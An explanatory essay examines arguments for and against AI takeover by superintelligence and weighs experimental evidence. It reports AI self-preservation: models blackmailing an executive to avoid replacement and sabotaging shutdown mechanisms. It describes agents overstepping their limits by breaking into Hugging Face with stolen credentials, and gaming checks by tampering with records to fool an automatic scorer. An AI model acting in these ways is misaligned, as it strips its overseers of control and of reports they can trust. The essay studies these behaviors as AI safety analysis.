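# Why superintelligence might lead to AI takeover, whether or not humans go extinct: the argument and its weak points

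## What an AI takeover is, and how it differs from human extinction

An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, and humans either did not knowingly grant that power or granted it on terms the AI breaks. Human extinction is the death of every human being. A person can think takeover likely and extinction unlikely, or dismiss takeover and still fear that weapons designed with AI will kill everyone, although popular accounts of AI risk often treat the two as one event. Experts disagree sharply about the whole subject. The computer scientist Yann LeCun finds the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (quoted in Bales's 2024 philosophy paper, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*), while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously.

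The worry about AI takeover starts from the fact that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and can do so because of their mental abilities rather than their strength. A system that planned, learned and cooperated better than humans might come to decide what happens to humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape many features of the AI systems they build. The comparison is a reason for caution, but any stronger conclusion needs a more detailed argument.

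### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy, science and persuasion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of such systems, sets a similar bar in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*: AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, whether economic, scientific or military. Carlsmith points to the limits of the brain as a reason to think human ability is not a natural ceiling. The brain must fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor can run about two billion cycles in the same time. Speed alone would not make a machine good at strategy, but a machine would escape many of the brain's constraints.

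Systems well short of superintelligence might also be dangerous. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at least at some tasks that confer power, such as military strategy or persuasion. It is easier to argue that a superintelligence, the extreme case, could take over, but harder to argue that anyone will build one soon.

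An agent is a system that pursues goals by planning and acting over many steps. In Carlsmith's example, a person who wants to be in New York buys a flight, double-checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. Some philosophers doubt that software can have goals at all. One view, which goes back to John Haugeland, is that a thing has goals only if it "gives a damn", which requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks this should shift our views somewhat but isn't decisive, because future systems might meet that condition and because a thinner kind of goal may be enough to make a system dangerous. A system that reliably selects whatever actions promote some result is a problem for the people in its way, whether or not it cares about anything. Saying that an AI "wants" something assumes only this thinner kind of goal.

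A misaligned system has goals that lead it to act seriously against what its developers intended. The standard is the developers' intention, not the good of humanity, so a system that faithfully runs a dictator's secret police is aligned in this sense. A system that merely lacks the skill to do what its developers want is not misaligned either.

Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them and to the world. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth, with or without extinction. This wording is based on the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which Carlsmith adopts.

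Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into someone wholly different without their informed consent, but not if they agreed to have their brains scanned and to live on as software.

Definitions of takeover differ on how the AIs get their power. Greenblatt uses a narrow definition, in which the AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, without any other group of humans controlling them, and seize effectively all the power held by civilisations originating on Earth. He excludes cases where the AIs acquire that power by paying or trading for it and largely honour the deals, as well as futures in which digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share.

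Some people use a broader definition, under which the world has been taken over once AI systems govern it and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Suppose that ministries and companies hand their decisions to AI systems contract by contract, because the systems decide better and more cheaply. The systems don't care about human values, but they keep every contract, and after fifty years humans decide nothing important. This is a takeover on the broad definition but not on Greenblatt's. Bales also restricts the word to cases where AI systems seize power, and sets aside the possibility that a world full of AI could become too complex for humans to understand or steer.

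The definition at the start of this section is narrow, but it does not require violence. An AI that gains control by deceit, or by making promises it later breaks, has taken over. The choice of definition matters when comparing estimates of how likely a takeover is. The broad definition includes futures that the narrow one excludes, so someone using it may give a higher estimate without disagreeing about what will happen.

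### From AI power to human disempowerment

Bales's paper examines the inference that if AIs gained vast power, humans would have to lose theirs. He thinks most discussion has passed over this inference too quickly, though it may seem obvious.

Bales begins with two ordinary meanings of "power". One party has power *over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. A good basketball coach has this kind of power over the players, with their consent and for their benefit. When such power is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination. Power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales is most concerned with the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, company and some meaning in it, and he calls the loss of that capacity incapacitation. He also describes disenfranchisement, a form of disempowerment that affects the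 species as a whole. Humanity is disenfranchised when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, whether by voting, through the whims of a single ruler or in any other way.

Nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated, but one party can gain power-to without another losing any. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and can do more with it, and the patients gain as well. A tempting short argument misses this distinction. It says that one party's gain in power is another's loss, that AIs will gain power, and that humans will therefore lose it. The first premise is true of domination but false of power-to. The standard reasoning about AI supports the second premise only for power-to, since it says that agents will seek money, technology and resources because these help with almost any goal. The argument is therefore invalid, because it uses "power" in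 two different senses.

Bales offers two ways to repair it. An AI might seek power over humans as a means, because it can use their labour or because people acting freely might switch it off or build a competitor. Or humans might lose out as a side effect, when an AI acquires power-to by taking resources that people need, or uses that power in ways that make the world less hospitable to them.

For superintelligence, the side-effect route looks more serious. Controlling humans is worthwhile only for an AI of middling ability, in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A less capable system cannot control people, and a far more capable one gains little from it because it can do the work better itself and has little to fear from human anger. The zone may not exist, since any system strong enough to dominate humans may already be too strong to need them. This upper limit on ability does not apply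 to taking resources, because a system that uses land, energy and raw materials deprives the people who depend on them, however little it needs or fears those people.

How much power an AI would take depends on what Bales, following other authors, calls the scope of its goals. A stock-trading system whose goal is to advise on a single trade within the next minute has next to no use for control of civilisation. If its goal is instead to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, then every further resource helps and even slight human interference hinders it. Large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement are plausible mainly for AIs with broad goals like this. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such goals.

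In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AIs might leave Earth alone because they have some minimal concern for humans, or because humans hold weapons that make an attack not worth the risk. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement, because humans have no say in events on the largest scale, but he leaves open whether it counts as disempowerment. It is a borderline case under the definition given above, because people still decide what happens to them but no longer decide what happens to the world.

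He ends with ten claims that support the inference. Four concern goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of those will have broad goals, humans will not have enough control to make the goals conducive to human flourishing, and the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power. Three concern means: goal-driven systems will be substantially more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks, they will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. The last three concern circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists, the AIs gain more from force than from peaceful cooperation, and they acquire power in settings where their gain is someone else's loss. Not all ten are necessary for radical disempowerment, and even together they would not guarantee it.

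Bales concludes that the matter is "unsettled". He finds the case for disempowerment relatively strong if the assumptions of the most worried writers hold, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Assuming superintelligence grants the claim about capability and makes the claims about numbers and the Goldilocks zone less important. It doesn't support the claims about goals or the claim that force beats cooperation, which are the parts of the argument for takeover that need the most support.

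### Takeover and extinction can come apart

Each of the four combinations of takeover and extinction could happen.

In a takeover that leads to extinction, AI systems might seize power and then expand their industry as fast as they can. They would take the biosphere apart for energy and material, and their waste heat would boil the oceans. Humans would die as a by-product, even though the systems have nothing against them. Redwood Research treats this as the basic way a takeover would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason at all to keep people alive.

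If the same systems placed a slight value on human survival, they would spend a small fraction of their resources on it, and people would live on, perhaps on an intact Earth, perhaps in a shelter on a ruined one. This would be takeover without extinction. People might survive for a very long time, possibly in comfort, but on terms they did not set and could not change.

Humans could go extinct without an AI takeover. Two states at war might each use obedient AI systems to design weapons. If one released an engineered pathogen and the other retaliated in kind, everyone could die even though no AI had sought power or disobeyed an order. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger comes from the raw power that superintelligence would confer and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and mistakenly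 conclude that there is no existential risk.

Neither takeover nor extinction occurs if superintelligent systems serve people who remain in charge, or if no one builds such systems. Most of the future's potential value could still be lost, for example if a small group used perfectly obedient AI to rule everyone else permanently.

Whether takeover alone is an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the AIs do with the world afterward and partly on one's values. Greenblatt expects the future would probably be much less good after a takeover, even if people survived. Carlsmith treats the claim that takeover would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise that needs its own argument.

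### The argument in six steps

The case for takeover comes down to six claims. All of them must hold for it to reach its conclusion.

1. Someone builds superintelligent agents.
2. Some of these agents have goals that conflict with what humans want.
3. Power over the world would serve those goals.
4. To the agents, seizing that power looks better than making a deal with humans.
5. The agents could win.
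6. Nobody stops them in time.

Extinction does not appear on the list. It is a further question, which arises only once the six claims have done their work.

Each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it, and the credence that matters here is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of a claim if the earlier ones are true. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build superintelligent agents can still ask how likely such agents would be to have conflicting goals.

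The claim that power would serve the agents' goals usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent the same useful subgoals, such as survival, resources and power. The last two claims overlap, but they cover different periods. Whether the agents could win depends on how a contest would go if they tried. Whether someone stops them in time depends largely on what happens in the months or years before any contest, when developers might discover the bad goals in testing or a government might halt the project. Stopping them would be easier after a warning shot, meaning a visible, limited failure of an AI system that could move people to act before a worse one. An intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI, would shorten the time available.

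Other writers divide the argument differently. Carlsmith also uses six premises, with 2070 as his deadline. First, it will become possible and affordable to build capable systems that plan and understand power. Second, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage (he suggests a threshold of a trillion dollars). Fifth, some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Sixth, this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

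Carlsmith uses two premises where this report makes one claim, that someone builds the agents. His premise about growth also covers the agents winning and not being stopped. His version does not depend on a single dominant system or a sudden leap in ability, because the power-seeking of many systems can add up.

A more compact version of the argument has four substantive premises and a deadline of 2100: humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it; if it can, it will; some of that AI will be misaligned; and some misaligned AI with that capability will try to disempower humanity. "Capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. But the premise about capability then has to cover the whole question of whether humans or other AIs could fight back. Neither this version nor Carlsmith's has a separate premise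 about the choice between force and a deal, although Bales's analysis suggests that choice matters a lot.

These arguments conclude that humans would lose power. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) go further, and theirs is the only one of these versions to claim that extinction is nearly certain. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. *The problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the same outlook more briefly, in five claims: AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level; superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way; it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals; building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction without such a response at "upward of 90%".

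The stronger conclusion, that humans go extinct, needs more than the premise that many goals make power useful. As *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* acknowledges, a wide variety of goals must also favour strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity. *The problem* supports this by claiming that most of the states of the world a superintelligence might try to bring about are incompatible with human life. That may well be true of possible states, but developers do not pick an AI's goals at random from everything possible, so the claim supports the premise less than it seems to.

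A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects that the book's thesis depends on three questions it does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. All three matter as much for takeover as for extinction. The premise about killing everyone matters only for extinction, so the six claims would be unaffected if it were false.

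On the first of those claims, no system meets the definition of superintelligence as of October 2026, and forecasts of when one will vary widely. MIRI says in an undated briefing that it would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it took more than twenty. In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within "the next year or two"; the first year has passed without it. Bales reports that some authors argue machines can never have general intelligence. He finds their argument inconclusive and agrees with those who say nobody understands general intelligence well enough to be confident about whether or when machines will have it. He also notes that many experts take seriously the possibility that it will arrive within decades. The deadlines of 2070 and 2100 allow for most of this range. Carlsmith adds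 that his main argument does not depend on the systems arriving by any particular date, though the date affects how much people can learn about them from today's AI.

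## Why a superintelligence might not want what we want

If someone builds superintelligent agents, the argument for takeover also requires that some of them have goals that conflict with what humans want. Its premise is that developers have good control over what a system does in training, but much poorer control over why the system does it. If so, even careful, well-meaning developers could produce a system with conflicting goals, although they choose how to train it and have a commercial interest in making it obedient.

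### What training rewards

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out the rules they follow. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, which an algorithm changes in two broad stages. In the first stage, the network predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers whenever a prediction is wrong. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the system answers questions or attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a person, another AI model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the scores on people's judgements.

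No one enters a goal into the system. The training algorithm responds to behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that in every situation that comes up in training, the best action for goal A is also the best action for goal B. A system that pursues A then earns the same score as one that pursues B, so which goal the system ends up with depends on something other than the score, perhaps on which goal the network can represent more simply. The difference becomes visible only in a new situation where A and B call for different actions.

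Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, or it might instead like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks from its owner, or seeing bright colours. They think it would most likely have a jumble of such preferences. While the AI can do little except paint, each of these preferences leads it to paint the barn red. If it becomes much more capable, it could satisfy them in other ways. It could make smooth movements without paint, and it may find easier ways to get approving looks than honest work. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which ends the AI would then pursue, and they think nobody else could know either.

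Another of their examples is a chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the first version, which they call unrealistically simple, the chatbot becomes superintelligent, keeps humans in cages, and makes them chat with it all day. In the next version, it prefers artificial conversation partners and has no further use for humans. They expect real training to introduce several such complications at once.

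These examples show that good performance in training is compatible with many goals, but not that the unintended goals are likely. Suppose the owner also trains the AI at night, with nobody watching and with brighter paint available in the wrong colour. An AI that worked only for approving looks would slack off when alone, and the training would correct it. So the dispute is partly about how many unintended goals developers can rule out this way, and partly about how dangerous the remaining ones would be.

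### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that something like this has happened once already. Natural selection favoured traits that left more surviving offspring, and it produced humans, who have hunger, lust, a taste for status and many other drives. In the conditions in which those drives evolved, acting on them tended to produce children. Then humans became clever enough to change their conditions. They invented contraception and use it. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any men do this. Some people take vows of celibacy. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that someone who knew only what selection favoured would have found this very hard to foresee.

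The comparison with evolution shows that a process can select strongly for one result and produce minds that pursue others. But as evidence about AI, it is a single case, and critics point out that training differs from evolution in important ways.

Evolution has no foresight, so it could not prepare people for contraception. Developers know that their systems will meet unfamiliar situations, and can train them on a wide range of these, including the ones that worry developers most. They can also penalise particular acts directly, and penalise harming people far more heavily than giving a clumsy answer. Human evolution had no equivalent, because selection acted on how many offspring an organism left, never on whether it cared about leaving them. Our ancestors could hardly have had genetic fitness as a goal, since they had no concept of a gene. A language model, by contrast, has processed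 a large part of what people have written about honesty and harm before developers start to reward it for good conduct.

Developers can also repeat their tests, whereas evolution ran once and nobody checked the results. They can put copies of a model in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence, and count how often the behaviour changes.

These differences make the comparison a poor basis for near-certainty. But developers' advantages are weakest when the system is superintelligent. They can train a system only in situations they can set up, and they cannot safely give it a real opportunity to take over the world to see what it does. They can penalise only what they or their automatic checks detect, so a penalty for deception may also favour deception that goes undetected. Repeating the tests doesn't help if they leave out the decisive situation. Someone who studied humans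 50,000 years ago, however patiently, would have found that sex leads to children but learned nothing about how people would respond to the contraceptive pill.

### Alignment by default

Some critics go further and think that a superintelligence built with roughly today's methods would probably not be catastrophically misaligned, a view called "alignment by default." Its defenders compare training to feeding a rat whenever it does one thing and shocking it whenever it does another, so that it learns to do the first. They argue that a developer who starts with a model that has learned how people talk and think, and rewards it when it does what people like, will likewise get a model that people like. They add that current assistants are mostly friendly and helpful, as their view predicts.

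They also separate flawed goals from catastrophic ones. Training will no doubt leave some odd preferences behind, but a strong and consistent penalty for harming people ought to leave few that favour killing or subjugating them. An AI with aims as modest as most people's could be misaligned in small ways without being a threat. (It is also unclear whether training produces stable goals at all.)

The usual reply is that good behaviour in a weak system is only weak evidence of how a strong one would behave. A weak system might behave well because it shares our values, or because it has other values but cannot yet gain anything by acting on them. If good behaviour is equally likely in both cases, seeing it should barely change how likely we think each one is.

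Defenders of alignment by default answer that we can see more than a model's behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a "chain of thought" that people can read and that some developers avoid training on. Defenders argue that current models are not yet good at hiding things, so any ambitions incompatible with ours should leave some trace in this reasoning. They say that nobody has observed a model reasoning its way towards taking over the world.

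This is the best argument for the view because the two possibilities predict different things here. It is less reassuring about superintelligence than about today's models, because the AI that likes approving looks would not plan to get them by force until it was capable enough to see how. Until then, its reasoning would look innocent because it would have nothing to hide, just as a person who has never heard of opioids will sincerely say that she has no interest in them. The argument also depends on what models' reasoning actually contains, and much more of that reasoning has been available to read since 2025.

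### The evidence up to 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) summarises what researchers knew before the current generation of agents. Hadshar reviewed the literature, compiled a database of cases and interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. She acknowledged that interviewing no sceptics was a limitation.

Hadshar distinguished two ways in which training can go wrong. In specification gaming, the developers reward something other than what they meant, and the system learns what they rewarded. For example, an AI scored by a camera on how well it paints a barn red could earn full marks by putting a red film over the lens. In goal misgeneralization, the developers reward the right thing, but the system acquires a different goal that coincides with it during training. For example, an AI might come to like the approving looks that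 accompany the behavior being rewarded.

The evidence for specification gaming was already strong. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to score most by driving in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. A healthcare system in use in 2019 predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses. The system did real harm through a badly chosen measure, but it was not an agent pursuing a goal.

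Greater ability may make the problem worse. In one experiment that Hadshar reviewed, more capable agents given a misspecified goal diverged further from the intended goal, sometimes quite suddenly. Such a sudden change would be hard to anticipate from tests on earlier systems.

Goal misgeneralization is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but Hadshar found few examples of it, and those were open to interpretation and harmless in themselves. She could not tell whether examples were scarce because goal misgeneralization is rare or because the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show it. She also found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes. Several of her interviewees said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern and that conceptual arguments mattered more. Hadshar judged the evidence "concerning but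 inconclusive".

### Tests that tempt models to misbehave

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the company's description of them. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces, where the models could act on their own and met obstacles to their goals. In the best-known scenario, Claude faced replacement and threatened to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when the scenario made this necessary for their goals. Models from every major provider Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do such things.

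In one variation, Anthropic removed the explicit goal from the instructions and told the model that its replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the assurance about the replacement, or simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic thought the behavior probably came from a mixture of a real desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup, but could not say how much each contributed.

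The tests show that a model's refusal to do harm when asked is weak evidence about what it will do under pressure. They don't show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the scenarios to make harmful action tempting. They also don't show that the models had any lasting goal of their own.

Critics of such experiments often cite work by Google DeepMind, but that work examined a different experiment, by the research group Palisade. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, particularly OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could carry on. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded that the model was trying to finish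 what it took to be its main task. When the team stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, as did o3 and o4-mini. When told to shut down only after finishing the task, the models complied perfectly.

The Palisade researchers agree that the models were trying to complete the task and had no general drive to survive, but they dispute how fully clear instructions solve the problem. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. Several models sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism, and how often they did so depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions where developers normally put their most important rules.

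*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* asks whether ambiguity might also explain the blackmail. Anthropic's results count against a simple version of that explanation, since harmful behaviour continued when the company added explicit safety warnings to the prompts.

In discussing the DeepMind team's findings, one of its members distinguished between a model that adopts whatever goal the user gives it in a session and a model that has its own goal, which it carries from one session to the next. The first is dangerous in the way a powerful tool is, but people can limit it by telling it which rules come first. The second is more worrying because better instructions would not remove its goal. An objector replied that the distinction matters less than it seems. If a model works out afresh in each session that being switched off would prevent it from succeeding, people face much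 the same risk as if it always wanted to survive.

Most test results so far suggest that the AI's goals come from its instructions. *SchemeArena* (2026) compared agents under pressure, with an explicit long-term goal, with both, and with neither. Adding the goal raised the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of an objective, to between 74 and 81 percent in four models, the most recent from 2025. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when a Google DeepMind team removed language stressing the importance of the goal, and such language almost never appears in the prompts that businesses use.

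That is only partly reassuring, because businesses may well give future agents long-term goals on purpose, and such agents may infer goals from much weaker cues. There is also contrary evidence. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz studied whether models would protect other models from shutdown, and one of them, Song, told Fortune that their prompts did not stress the importance of any task or goal. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model, with which it had a history of friendly interaction, in 99.7 percent of trials. If her description of the prompts is right, an emphatic instruction cannot explain this behavior, and the cause would have to be something the model learned in training, perhaps from human stories about loyalty.

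In all these experiments, a model may treat the situation as a possible test. In the shutdown environment, Gemini often raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. The DeepMind team compares this to a player in an escape room who hears a voice say that taking the key will end the game early, and assumes that the voice is part of the game. On this reading, some alarming behaviour is only an attempt to solve the puzzle as the model interprets it. Good results are also less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and more capable models will recognise tests more easily. Evidence from outside the laboratory is therefore especially valuable.

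### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specific weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

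The most detailed account of their reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Around 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as the investigators understood, nobody had built the research model to misbehave as a demonstration.

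ExploitGym's creators did not mean to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and quickly found a way to produce the right answers. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they set out to learn how it worked in order to deceive it. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

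In the Hugging Face incident, an agent could have several motives, according to METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Early reports gave a simpler motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's initial account that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she expected the same when she joined the investigation.

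| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For around 60 percent of these agents, the main motive was to understand the scorer. AI systems classified the motives, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

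The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. In the records that METR examined for this, they often said so, and some asked whether it was ethical. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. These concerns seldom made much difference. METR searched all the records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

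This is the barn-painting problem on a large scale. OpenAI wanted agents that solve problems within the rules. These agents behaved as though what mattered was a passing score, and when the rules got in the way, they pursued the score knowing that the instructions forbade what they were doing. Ambiguous wording could explain the results of the shutdown tests, but it does not explain this behavior. The idea that the agents were playing along with a fiction does not explain it well either, since they discussed Hugging Face as a real company outside their task.

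Some of what the agents did doesn't fit score-seeking either. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. After pressure from other agents, one with a large remaining budget decided that its own prospects were already poor: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent* offers a possible explanation. If developers train agents in groups and reward the group's success, agents may learn to give up their own reward to benefit others. METR reports that, according to one researcher, the agents had been through some training in collaboration. Whether this caused the sacrifices is unknown. If it did, a habit that developers had encouraged for good reasons also led agents to make sacrifices that helped with cheating, which the developers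 did not want.

This partly supports the claim that a superintelligence would have conflicting goals. It shows that current training can produce agents that knowingly act against their instructions, together, for days. Hadshar's observation that there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking is also out of date, at least if credentials and control of other people's computers count as power. But the agents sought these things in order to pass a test, and the investigators describe no plan to control anything once the test was over. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Estimating what stronger systems will want depends on the answers to both questions.

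Cotra writes that six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or looked at an answer file. The incident feels to her more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover, and she thinks another jump of the same size in ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to establish themselves secretly inside an AI company. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, notes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tampered with records to fool the automatic scorer. Both observations can be right, because the agents had learned to deceive whatever was grading them, and in this case they believed it was a machine.

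The incident also changes the argument about chains of thought. It supports the defenders of alignment by default on one point, because the agents described their schemes candidly in reasoning that investigators could read. But the defenders had also inferred that the models' aims were innocent because the reasoning they read seemed innocent, and that inference no longer holds for these models. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

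### Whether better methods will arrive in time

The arguments so far are about current techniques, but someone could build a superintelligence with different ones. The title *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* doesn't limit the claim to current techniques, but Yudkowsky and Soares often do. *Book Review*, whose author agrees with most of the book, words the limit as "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". The limited claim is considerably weaker than the title, and some people who reject the title accept it.

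Getting from the weaker claim to the stronger one requires one of two further premises. The first is that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, either because it comes very soon or because earlier AI systems change little. The second is that the world will have changed, but none of the changes will help enough. Yudkowsky and Soares don't commit to an early date, so they need the second premise, and critics complain that their book hardly argues for it. By the time superintelligence is possible, developers may have worked with very capable systems for years and seen many of them misbehave, with consequences bad enough to study. AI may also help them work out what to do.

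People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's outlook reply that today's work is relevant but insufficient. Researchers might remove every kind of misbehaviour they can observe and still fail with the first system able to take over, because the decisive situation arises only once such a system exists, which also limits the tests. This is a good reason to doubt that progress will be enough, but near-certainty that it won't be would require an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet.

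Whether developers can solve alignment depends largely on help from AI. Yudkowsky reportedly thinks that humans made vastly more intelligent by genetic engineering would have a decent chance of solving it. If so, the obstacle is too little research ability, and AI systems might provide more. But enhanced humans would presumably still have human motives, whereas it is uncertain what motives AI systems doing the research would have. Developers would need systems that are capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy enough that people can rely on their solutions.

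The Hugging Face investigation tested this on a small scale. METR and its partners had over a thousand extremely long records and six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They say they could not have done the work in that time without AI. But the agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that were hard to check. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent being studied had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to someone else's software, with an innocent-looking description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the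 change.

Better instructions improved the results somewhat, and more capable models will presumably make fewer plain mistakes. Dishonesty is harder to deal with. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

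## Why power would be useful for most goals

A misaligned system endangers humanity only if its goals give it a reason to seek power. A system that cared only about writing tidy comments in its code would be misaligned but probably harmless. The argument for takeover therefore depends on the claim that such cases are rare, because power helps with almost any goal. If that is right, people can expect a superintelligence to have a reason to seek power even if they don't know its goals.

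### The thesis and the inference inside it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form. Bostrom listed five things that almost any agent could use: survival, the preservation of its current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a robot cannot fetch coffee after someone has switched it off. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will end up with fewer if someone rewrites it to hate paperclips. An AI that wants to prove theorems could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). Many of these things are forms of power, meaning the ability to get what one wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial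 agents pursue power by default?*, thinks one could argue that all the plausible candidates are.

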